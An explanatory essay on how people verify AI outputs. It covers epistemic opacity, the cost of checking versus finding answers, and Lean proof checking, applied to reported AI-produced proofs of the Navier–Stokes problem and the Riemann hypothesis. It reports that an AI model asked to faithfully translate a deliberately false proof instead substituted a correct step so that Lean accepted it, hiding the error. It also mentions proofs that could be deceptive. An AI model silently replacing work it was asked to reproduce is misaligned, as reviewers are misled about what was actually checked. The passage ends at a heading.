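# Checking what machines tell us: human verification of AI outputs and the conditions for accepting them as knowledge

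## What it means to check a machine's answer

Verifying the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out whether it is true or correct, by a method that could have shown it to be false. People already check what other people tell them, and they check their instruments. AI systems produce answers faster and in greater volume, including some that the person asking could not have worked out alone. Two fields have studied the problem. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge, examines the grounds for belief. Theoretical computer science measures how much work it takes to find an answer and how much to check one.

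*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes a team that looked for existing drugs to use against Covid-19 with BenevolentAI, a search system that combines biomedical databases, drug-industry data and research papers. The search found baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. If nobody on the team could have searched the same material by hand, what would justify them in believing that baricitinib is a sound choice?

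### True, verified, justified, understood

People often confuse four things about a machine's answer: whether it is true, whether someone has verified it, whether someone is justified in believing it (believes it on good grounds), and whether someone understands why it is true. Philosophers disagree about which combination amounts to knowledge. Luciano Floridi's definitions of information and knowledge are one proposal.

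Any one of the four can easily be present without another. The product of 83 and 97 was 8051 before anybody multiplied them, so an answer can be true even if nobody has verified it. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home because a normally accurate forecaster predicted sun, and then gets soaked, had good grounds for a false belief.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) uses a thought experiment to distinguish verifying a result from understanding it. "Super-scientist Susan" knows every calculation in a computer simulation and has checked each one. She may still not see how a value at one step depends on earlier values, and may be unable to say what the result would have been if one calculation had gone wrong. Climate scientists are in a related position. HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, gave a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Beisbart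 argues that scientists can know why the model produced this figure, because they know its starting conditions and dynamics and have evidence that the program solves the equations closely enough. Understanding, on the account he takes from the philosopher Hills, also requires being able to say how the figure would change under slightly different assumptions, such as another treatment of clouds, and he considers this extremely hard.

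Feeling sure of an answer is different from checking it. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust, a psychological confidence that can grow out of familiarity alone, from reliance, which rests on consistent performance and on outputs that people can verify. In *The Epistemic Suite*, Kelly (2025) argues that language models do their damage by making readers feel sure, because readers mistake a confident tone, a tidy structure and a citation for reasons.

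### Direct, delegated and track-record checks

In a direct check, a person follows the reasoning or looks at the fact that shows whether the output is correct, as when a diner adds up a restaurant bill.

In a delegated check, another machine or procedure checks the answer, and people check that machine or procedure. For example, a shopkeeper who feeds banknotes through a forgery detector no longer inspects each note, but she occasionally tests whether the detector rejects a note she knows is forged.

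In a track-record check, people accept an output because the system has been right often enough on similar, independently tested cases. They don't examine the output itself. Most people treat tomorrow's weather forecast this way, since anyone could compare earlier forecasts with the actual weather.

Checking every output directly takes attention and competence, so people look for substitutes. One is to delegate the check, but then they need a reason to trust whoever or whatever performs it. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives the example of a simulation of residential segregation that starts from a random distribution of households. If the random number generator is faulty, researchers cannot trust the results, however sound the rest of the program is. Another substitute is a track record, but it carries over only to cases that resemble the tested ones, and it does not identify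 individual errors. If a forecaster is right nine days in ten, nobody can tell from the record which day's forecast will be wrong.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

Some direct checks take little work. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest in which he had five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator. Dividing by each prime in turn works, but the first one that divides 8051 is 83, the twenty-third prime. Pomerance spent a couple of minutes looking for a shortcut, began dividing too late and failed to solve the problem. The shortcut was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, whether or not they would have found the shortcut.

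The gap between checking factors and finding them widens as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two primes of 1,000 digits each. Confirming the two factors takes a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible. Nobody has proved that no fast method exists, though, and past estimates of the difficulty have turned out wrong. A *Scientific American* column in the 1970s estimated that factoring one 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, but by 1994 it had been factored using Pomerance's algorithm, the quadratic sieve.

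A check of this kind does not depend on the method that produced the answer. If a method produces a possible divisor of a number, a single division shows whether it is correct. Pomerance points out that mathematicians can therefore use the method without a theorem that it works in general. Some attempts fail and yield only the useless divisor 1, but the user sees this at once. Cook applies the same reasoning to generative AI, which he calls notoriously unreliable. He says this unreliability is tolerable where verifying an answer is far easier than generating one.

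Finding an answer can take more work than checking one because finding means going through candidates, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains, while checking deals with one candidate at a time. Anyone who can check answers can therefore also find them, though slowly, by proposing candidates and testing each in turn. Whether this long search can always be avoided is the subject of the P versus NP problem, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

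Outside such problems, checking an answer can take as much work as producing it, or more. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, contrasts sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, with adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking usually means doing the sum again. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) attributes this partly to the number of acceptable answers. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can find it can check a proposed answer by comparing the two. When there are many correct answers, finding one gets easier, but telling right answers from nearly right ones may stay difficult.

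Some claims are also hard to check directly because the outcome takes years to observe. An AI system can claim within a second that a treatment lengthens life over ten years. To check this directly, researchers must follow patients for ten years, however much computing power they have. They must compare patients who receive the treatment with similar patients who do not, because no patient can live through both courses.

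*Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult open-ended mathematics, offers some hope that AI systems could check one another's work with little effort. Three language models judged their own solutions step by step, and human annotators decided which steps were right. Each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problems. This is a lower bar than it sounds, because a model that approved all of its own steps would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, making the two shares equal. To do better, a model only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The measurement also depended on people who could follow the mathematics.

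*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible scientific claims with little extra effort, whereas a better verifier still has to go through the claims one by one. That seems right for direct checks by people. Wei describes a way around this for some tasks. Writing an answer key, or a thorough set of tests for a program, takes effort once, and every proposed answer is then easy to check. This turns the direct check into a delegated one, and people then have to make sure that the key is right and the tests cover enough.

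### Epistemic opacity

When people cannot check an output directly, they tend to turn to the process that produced it, which they often cannot follow either. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definition that most of the later debate starts from. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Durán and Formanek read these elements as the steps of a justification. On their reading, a process is opaque to a person when she cannot access and check every step.

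Because opacity is defined relative to a person and a time, much of it is temporary and can be removed with more time or skill. A few lines of machine code are opaque to a beginner but transparent to an engineer who knows the processor's circuits. Afroogh and colleagues similarly distinguish the opacity of AI models by audience. Developers may be unable to interpret the computation, scientists may see no scientific rationale in it, and lay users may have no common-sense picture of what it does.

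In Humphreys's stronger sense of opacity, a process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if it is impossible, "given the nature of X", for X to know all the relevant elements. He holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. Someone who checked one step per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would get through 288 million steps in a forty-year career, which is fewer than an ordinary processor performs in a second.

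Durán and Formanek take "impossible" here to mean beyond what a person can do with finite time, space and mental capacity. If only logical contradictions counted as impossible, nothing would be essentially opaque, since there is no contradiction in a human being surveying a trillion steps. Julian Newman blames opacity on poor software engineering and holds that well-structured programs do not have it. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering hides detail on purpose, so that a programmer can work at one level without seeing the level below.

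Beisbart's objection is more fundamental because it concerns what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large stretches of computation, a scientist can know their results because there are few of them. If they are single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. He would rather call a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

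Even essential opacity belongs to a particular process, and the same result may later be reached without it. Humphreys grants that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need simulation. The output of an opaque process can also still be checkable. If a factoring program returns 83 and 97, the user can multiply them and compare the product with the original number without knowing how the program works.

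### Following the grounds, or relying on the process

The hard cases are those in which a person can check neither the output nor the steps that led to it. Some philosophers hold that the person must then be able to follow the grounds for the output in some other form. As Durán, who rejects this view, defines it, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it, and the person has reasons to believe that account. For baricitinib, the account is a graph of the drug's effects, including its inhibition of AAK1, a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells. Kelly similarly wants people to ask how a language model produced a claim before they ask whether the claim is true.

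The rival view is that a reliable process is enough to justify accepting an output, as when a screening programme accepts an AI system's readings of mammograms because the system did well in trials. Durán calls his version computational reliabilism: a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable algorithm, one that gives true outputs most of the time. The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who pointed out that a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

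Anyone who demands the grounds for a machine's answer has to say what would count as showing them. Many tools meant to explain an AI model approximate it with a second, simpler model. Afroogh and colleagues object that if the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would not have been opaque, so the explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

Durán himself discusses an awkward case for reliability. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort some 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". By Durán's account, it was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, roughly what guessing would give, which suggests that the network had found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that facial traits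 can justify believing someone is a criminal.

One problem is that a machine's past accuracy is a guide to new cases only if they resemble the earlier ones. About two in five of the photographs showed people who had been convicted of a crime or were wanted by the police. Suppose the network were still right 95 per cent of the time, for criminals and non-criminals alike, in a population where one person in a hundred is a criminal. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 criminals and 495 others, so about five out of six accusations would be false.

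Durán's remedy is to ask for more than measured accuracy. He defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, and the evidence for it has to include how people built and maintained the algorithm, the expertise they brought to it and the scrutiny of a scientific community. This may bring back the demand for grounds, now applied to the algorithm instead of the output. Durán and Formanek had already conceded something similar for simulations, where a researcher who considers a checking procedure reliable must be able to give reasons for thinking so. Those reasons may depend on further procedures, which also need checking. Durán and Formanek ask where this chain of checkers ends and say they cannot answer.

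## What the computer check of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof establishes

Mathematicians can keep the chain of checkers short by using a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step of a proof once someone has written it in the program's formal language. Anyone who trusts the program doesn't have to trust the proof's author, whether that author is a person or a machine. OpenAI relied on such a check in September 2026 when it announced that its AI agents had solved a famous problem about fluids.

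### The problem and the announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change over time. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have asked whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. Charles Fefferman's official formulation has four versions, and a proof of any one of them solves the problem. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D allow a smooth outside force, and state that for some starting flow and some force, no smooth solution lasts for all time. A and C concern unlimited space, while B and D concern space that repeats periodically.

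On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C, which also yields D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the history. A week earlier the company's researchers had heard a rumour that others had solved two of the prize problems, and they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. The agents ran on an unreleased model and could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. Some groups tried to prove A or B, others C or D. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a widely used proof assistant.

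The written version, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is about 165 pages long. In its main theorem, a fluid starts at rest and moves under a smooth force confined to a bounded region. As time approaches 1, the fluid's speed grows without limit, although its total kinetic energy stays bounded. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations under some force, because one can add up the other terms and call whatever is left over the force. But when the flow blows up, this remainder normally blows up too. OpenAI's construction is a spinning column of fluid that narrows as it speeds up, surrounded by small, rapid pulses. The pulses cancel the terms that blow up, which leaves a smooth force.

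The kinetic energy stays bounded because the column's volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows. Let τ be the time left before blowup and h a fixed positive number below 1/100. The speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h), and the volume shrinks like τ^(3/2−h). Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so it behaves like τ^(1/2−3h), which tends to zero as τ does.

The proof involves a force acting on the fluid, so even if it is right, it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without one. A and B, if true, would rule this out.

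Hardly anyone could have read 165 pages of new analysis by the evening of the announcement. Yet Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), published the same day, reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but cautioned that the result still had to hold up to further scrutiny. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, notes how new it is to post a formal proof together with the readable one, as OpenAI did. Until very recently, producing a formal proof was extremely tedious. Other mathematicians have begun to wait for Lean before they publish. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had announced related work with Levent Alpöge hours before OpenAI, held back one result because its Lean verification had not finished.

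### How Lean checks a proof

Someone first states the theorem in Lean's language. Words such as "smooth" or "energy" must refer to exact definitions, which come either from Mathlib, a large shared library of formalised mathematics, or from the author's own files.

A person or AI system then supplies a proof, usually by writing short commands called tactics, such as a command to simplify an equation. The tactics build a proof term, which is a complete record of the inferences and is usually too detailed for anyone to read.

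A comparatively small program called the kernel checks the proof term. In Lean's logic a statement is a type, roughly as "integer" is the type of 5 in programming, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term rule by rule and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement.

In a handbook on Lean's kernel, ammkrn explains that tactics do not need to be trusted, however complicated they are. A faulty tactic may fail to produce an acceptable term, but it cannot make the kernel accept a bad one. GPT-6 Astra does not need to be trusted either, just as the factoring methods that Pomerance described did not.

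Lean has three standard axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. One lets users treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another makes objects equal once a mathematician has grouped them as equivalent, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction. The third picks an element from any collection known not to be empty. Authors can add their own axioms, but their theorems then hold only if those axioms do.

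An author can also write "sorry" in place of a proof to leave a gap while working on something else. Lean then treats the unproved statement as an axiom. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of Lean's manual, the Lean Language Reference, such a gap is easy to miss. Two blue ticks appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof depends on an earlier result that contains a "sorry". To check for gaps, a user can have Lean list all the axioms the theorem depends on. If the list includes "sorryAx", there is a gap in the proof or in a result it depends on.

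These checks are enough to guard against honest mistakes. The manual recommends further checks for proofs that may be deceptive, including any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed. Lean files are programs, so building them can run arbitrary code. They can also change how Lean interprets a statement, so a theorem that looks like a statement about Navier–Stokes on the screen might mean something else.

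The strictest check in the manual uses a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, has the kernel check it again outside that environment, and confirms that the submitted theorem is the one in the trusted file. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, comparator also rejects proofs that use any axiom outside an agreed list. It can run a second, independent kernel, so that a false proof would pass only if both kernels accepted it.

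### What people still have to check

According to the Lean Language Reference, people who rely on a proof that comparator has accepted still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, and that comparator and its isolated environment work. They also assume that the trusted file contains no mistakes.

A flaw in the logic or the kernel would cast doubt on every theorem in Mathlib, so many people besides OpenAI's readers have a reason to look for one. But the trusted statement of each new theorem needs its own check by someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics.

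OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the public repository with the Lean files, describes the formal theorem in ordinary words. For every positive viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), there are smooth starting data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts for all time. This description matches version C, but a reader still has to check that the code, including its definitions, means the same thing.

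If the code did not require the force to be smooth, the theorem would be trivial. When velocity and pressure are smooth, the terms of the equations add up to something smooth, which cannot equal a force that jumps. Choosing any such force would be enough to prove that no smooth solution exists. Lean would accept this proof, and the list of axioms would look normal.

Lean users had already faced this worry in January 2026, when someone else claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of their online forum, Tomas Skrivan noted that the claim used an existing formal statement of the problem. He recalled that the repository that statement came from was mostly AI-generated and had many issues.

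The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* therefore goes a little too far in suggesting that a public Lean proof removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics. Anyone can re-run the check, so nobody has to trust OpenAI about the inferences, but the check doesn't show whether the definitions are right. In *The Wandering Must Continue*, an essay defending pure mathematics, Park (2026) argues that recognising whether a formal statement means what people intend takes human judgment, and that this is often the hardest part of the subject. For a single theorem, the task is at least limited, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

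The main theorem of the written proof also includes more than version C, since its fluid starts from rest and reaches unbounded speed at a known time. By OpenAI's description, the two formal theorems cover only the breakdown statements C and D, so a reader has to rely on the 165-page written proof for the rest.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean check does not extend to those pages.

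Autoformalisation, the use of AI to put mathematics into a formal language, can mean two different tasks. In the first, an AI system is given a theorem already stated correctly in Lean and a supposed proof in ordinary language, and must produce any Lean proof of the theorem that doesn't use "sorry" or extra axioms. In the second, the system must translate the whole text faithfully, so that the formal argument matches the written one. Only a faithful translation can show that the written argument is correct.

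Their simplest example is the claim that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a false proof of it. The proof relies on the false statements that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative in the given range. The product expands to x³ + x² − x − 1, which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The factor x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

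The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is at least zero when x ≥ −1, so the claim follows. Bastounis and colleagues gave the false proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The model returned a proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. A user who looked only at Lean's result would think the false proof had passed.

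Lean worked as intended here, but the criterion for success is a problem. The AI system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its attempt until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. If a written step is false, Lean won't accept a faithful version of it, so the system has to replace the step to succeed. A successful formalisation may therefore hide errors in the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean code. Lemma 8.6 of the written proof concerns a function F of two variables that repeats in both directions and has average zero. An operator N takes the rate of change of such a function in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ reverses this. The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

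The difference comes from an infinite sum. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. Applying N⁻¹ can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives by a further |k|^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4), so each contributes at most about 1/|k|³ to the result. The sum of these contributions over all pairs of whole numbers is finite, because in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. The Lean proof instead starts from order m + 1 and applies an auxiliary result that needs four more derivatives, so it requires m + 5 and leaves a sum of terms like 1/|k|⁴.

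The written bound is stronger, and anyone familiar with Fourier series can follow the calculation and see that it works, but Lean has not checked it. The theorem is unaffected because F is smooth, so it has a fifth extra derivative as well as a fourth. Everything in the formal proof that depends on this lemma uses the weaker bound, and the kernel has accepted it.

The second mismatch is more fundamental. Building a flow that blows up does not by itself prove version C, because a different, smooth flow might satisfy the same equations with the same force. Lemma 10.5 of the written proof rules this out by showing that two such solutions must have the same velocity. The proof of the lemma needs a bound on a term that involves the pressure.

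In the written proof, this bound depends on a single quantity, which measures how large the difference between the two velocities is inside a region of radius R. In the Lean version, it also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The written proof cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators that link pressure to velocity. The Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem and covers the rest with another inequality. The second quantity comes from a derivative in that inequality. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment and the written bound only at almost every moment.

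Bastounis and colleagues also gave both passages to GPT-6 Astra, which described the same discrepancies after about three minutes on each. They had told the model that they suspected a mistranslation, so its agreement adds little to their own line-by-line comparison of the two texts. They call this manual checking delicate and highly time-consuming, and they expect further mismatches. They also predict substantial ones in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but they have made only a preliminary examination of that proof.

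They do not claim that the written Navier–Stokes proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (early November 2026) reports that Hansen believes the code reflects a genuine solution, different from the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

That reply is plausible, and it fits the wording of the repository, where OpenAI offers formalisations of the "results" in its papers and doesn't mention their arguments. But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the one that few people will ever read. The proof that mathematicians are studying still needs ordinary peer review, because a mistake in it could mislead people who want to use its methods elsewhere, even though the theorem is true.

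### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result, which they summarise by saying that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. They compare translation with the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case.

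Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook. Its author picks an equation from a long list, with whole-number coefficients, unknowns x₁ to xₖ and a parameter n. The author defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then N and r don't exist, and a faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the passage.

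The equation x₁ + x₂ = n has a solution for every n (x₁ = n, x₂ = 0), so r does not exist. A careless translation into Lean can still compile, because Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code then sets N to 0 and r to 1, and the identity is true for 1. Lean therefore accepts the theorem, even though r is undefined under the textbook's definition.

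According to the theorem, no program can decide in every case whether such a number exists when there are nine or more unknowns, even with a device that solves the halting problem. For a single n, showing that an equation has no solution can mean ruling out infinitely many candidates, which is already as hard as the halting problem. Finding out whether any suitable n exists adds a second unbounded search. Adding further layers to the definition produces harder and harder versions without end.

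The theorem rules out a program that responds to every such text with either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. It doesn't rule out a program that may also answer "I don't know", and it is still possible for a mathematician to check one translation of one paper. Similarly, programmers often prove that a particular program halts, which is consistent with Turing's theorem.

A careful translator can also write the existence of N into the Lean theorem as an explicit assumption, an option the textbook example leaves out. The theorem is then weaker than the textbook's, but anyone who reads it can see what is missing.

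For these reasons, we can't infer from the theorem how often AI systems mistranslate real mathematics. Both mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof arose because the system was free to find any proof that Lean would accept, not because of an undefined number.

A project by Meta is more informative about practice. In the spring of 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations, and relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote two Lean users who looked at the results. Jack McCarthy examined a book in which Meta reported formalising 56 per cent of the target statements, and he could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the successes appeared to be things already in Mathlib. These forum comments cover only parts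 of the collection, so they don't give an error rate for the whole, but they show that AI reviewers missed mistakes that people who knew Lean found quickly.

Meta's errors are also more serious than OpenAI's mismatches, because they affect the statements themselves. A wrong definition in a shared library can invalidate whatever other people build on it.

The amount people still have to read therefore depends more on the number of statements than on the length of the proofs. Anthropic, another AI company, recently formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem fits on one line: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Many people could check that the Lean statement matches it. Checking the Navier–Stokes statement takes more expertise, because the reader must also examine how the code defines a smooth force and a solution.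 In a formalised library of textbooks, people have to check thousands of statements.

### Where the result stands

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which organises the prize, wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) of 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled". It called its evaluation process "deliberately unhurried" and promised updates. This is its latest known statement as of December 2026. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize.

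The Dreamers, a website that summarises the prize rules, gives three conditions for considering a solution: publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. If that summary is right, the institute cannot consider the proof before September 2028. General acceptance will probably require specialists to work through the written argument as well as re-run the Lean check. According to Hindustan Times, specialists were still trying to follow the argument in early November, and many mathematicians were complaining that AI companies' papers are almost impossible for people to understand.

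## A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one has yet explained

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had produced it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released the proof only as Lean code, whereas mathematicians who struggled with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had a paper to read. In a four-page note he admitted that he was not yet expert in parts of the argument.

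### The hypothesis and the release

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, estimates how many there are below any number x, but the true count is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann had linked the size of this error to the zeta function, which takes one complex number and returns another. A complex number is a point on a plane, and its real part is its horizontal position. The inputs for which the function returns zero are called its zeros. The trivial zeros are −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2.

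A zero with real part β contributes an error that grows roughly like x^β. The nontrivial zeros come in pairs whose real parts add to 1, so a zero to the left of 1/2 would have a partner to the right of it. The error is therefore smallest if they all have real part 1/2. When x is a trillion, x^(1/2) is a million, but a zero with real part 3/4 could push the error towards a billion.

Almost nobody doubted the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* mentions a 2021 paper in which Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed by computer that trillions of zeros lie on the critical line. But there are infinitely many zeros, so no such search could prove the hypothesis.

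Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers who unpacked Alpöge's archive counted 175,187 files, containing about 17 million lines of code and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. One final theorem states the Riemann hypothesis, and four others extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The proof doesn't cover the wider families of L-functions that mathematicians often include in the "generalised" hypothesis.

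Alpöge wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he had decided not to publish it. Three days later he said he had been joking, according to the Techno-Science article *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

By Alpöge's account, the work took from 6 October to 16 November, and he chose the approach. He had a simpler "toy" problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to a setting where they might also work together on the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

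The argument is based on a method that the mathematician Stepanov used on a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov counted points on a curve by building a polynomial that is zero several times over at each of them, as (x − 3)² is zero twice over at x = 3. A nonzero polynomial of degree d can be zero m times over at no more than d/m points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to being zero several times over, so Alpöge and Claude imitated this property with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

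According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with this whole idea. But in the passage of the note that thezvi reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes only that the toy problem "led us" to the chain and that Claude suggested the chain's length, √X for a sum over primes up to X.

He was open about what he had not mastered. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) singles out higher-rank automorphic forms, a class of highly symmetric functions, as an example. In a footnote that Hindustan Times quotes, he warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

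Nobody can check this division of labour the way they checked the proof, because Lean code doesn't show who had which idea. Alpöge also works for the company that sells Claude, and he made the announcement a day after its stock-market debut. In his note, he called the cynical reading of the timing false.

### Does the code state the real hypothesis?

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement of 21 November in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified "both the statement and the proof". Hindustan Times was therefore wrong about the Riemann proof when it claimed, in an article written after 24 November, that nobody beyond Alpöge's team had yet reported comparing the formal statement with the real hypothesis.

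In ordinary words, the formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The definition excludes 1 for a technical reason. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an artificial value there. Excluding 1 keeps that value out of the hypothesis. The American Institute of Mathematics used the same definition in a list of open problems and explained it as the claim that any zero whose real part lies between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. The two wordings agree because mathematicians proved long ago that every nontrivial zero has a real part between 0 and 1.

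Alpöge didn't write this statement, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before his proof existed. In the same project they proved a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes, which would have been difficult if their definitions had been badly wrong. Two separate tools confirmed that the statement Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib, and members of the community read the definitions.

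Readers who still distrust Mathlib's zeta function can check a statement about adding up divisors instead of one about complex functions. Maier reports that the proof, combined with an existing formalisation, also yields Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Under this inequality, the divisors of every whole number n above 5040 add up to less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where γ is Euler's constant and e^γ is about 1.781. (The inequality just fails at 5040 itself, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the bound is about 19,237.) If Mathlib's version of the hypothesis were weaker than the real one, nobody should have been able to derive Robin's inequality from it.

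### The independent checkers

Like any software, Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Programmers have therefore written several versions of its kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled every file and had Lean's own kernel check the proof again. He and others then ran other checkers on an exported copy that contains no runnable code. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that nanoda, a checker written in Rust, took about 28 minutes and con-leche a little over three. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its limit on computing steps in five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

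Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. This shortens the chain of checkers, but somebody still has to make sure that those formal proofs establish the right property.

A few runs were unfinished on 22 November, including the kernel stage of the official comparator run, which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalised mathematics, had said he was waiting for. Three days later Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published much shorter proofs of the same five theorems. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, his team ran comparator on the new code and it passed. The result therefore no longer depends on the long runs. Together, the checks leave very little doubt about the logic, and Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything "fishy" was approximately zero.

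### What people understood of earlier computer proofs

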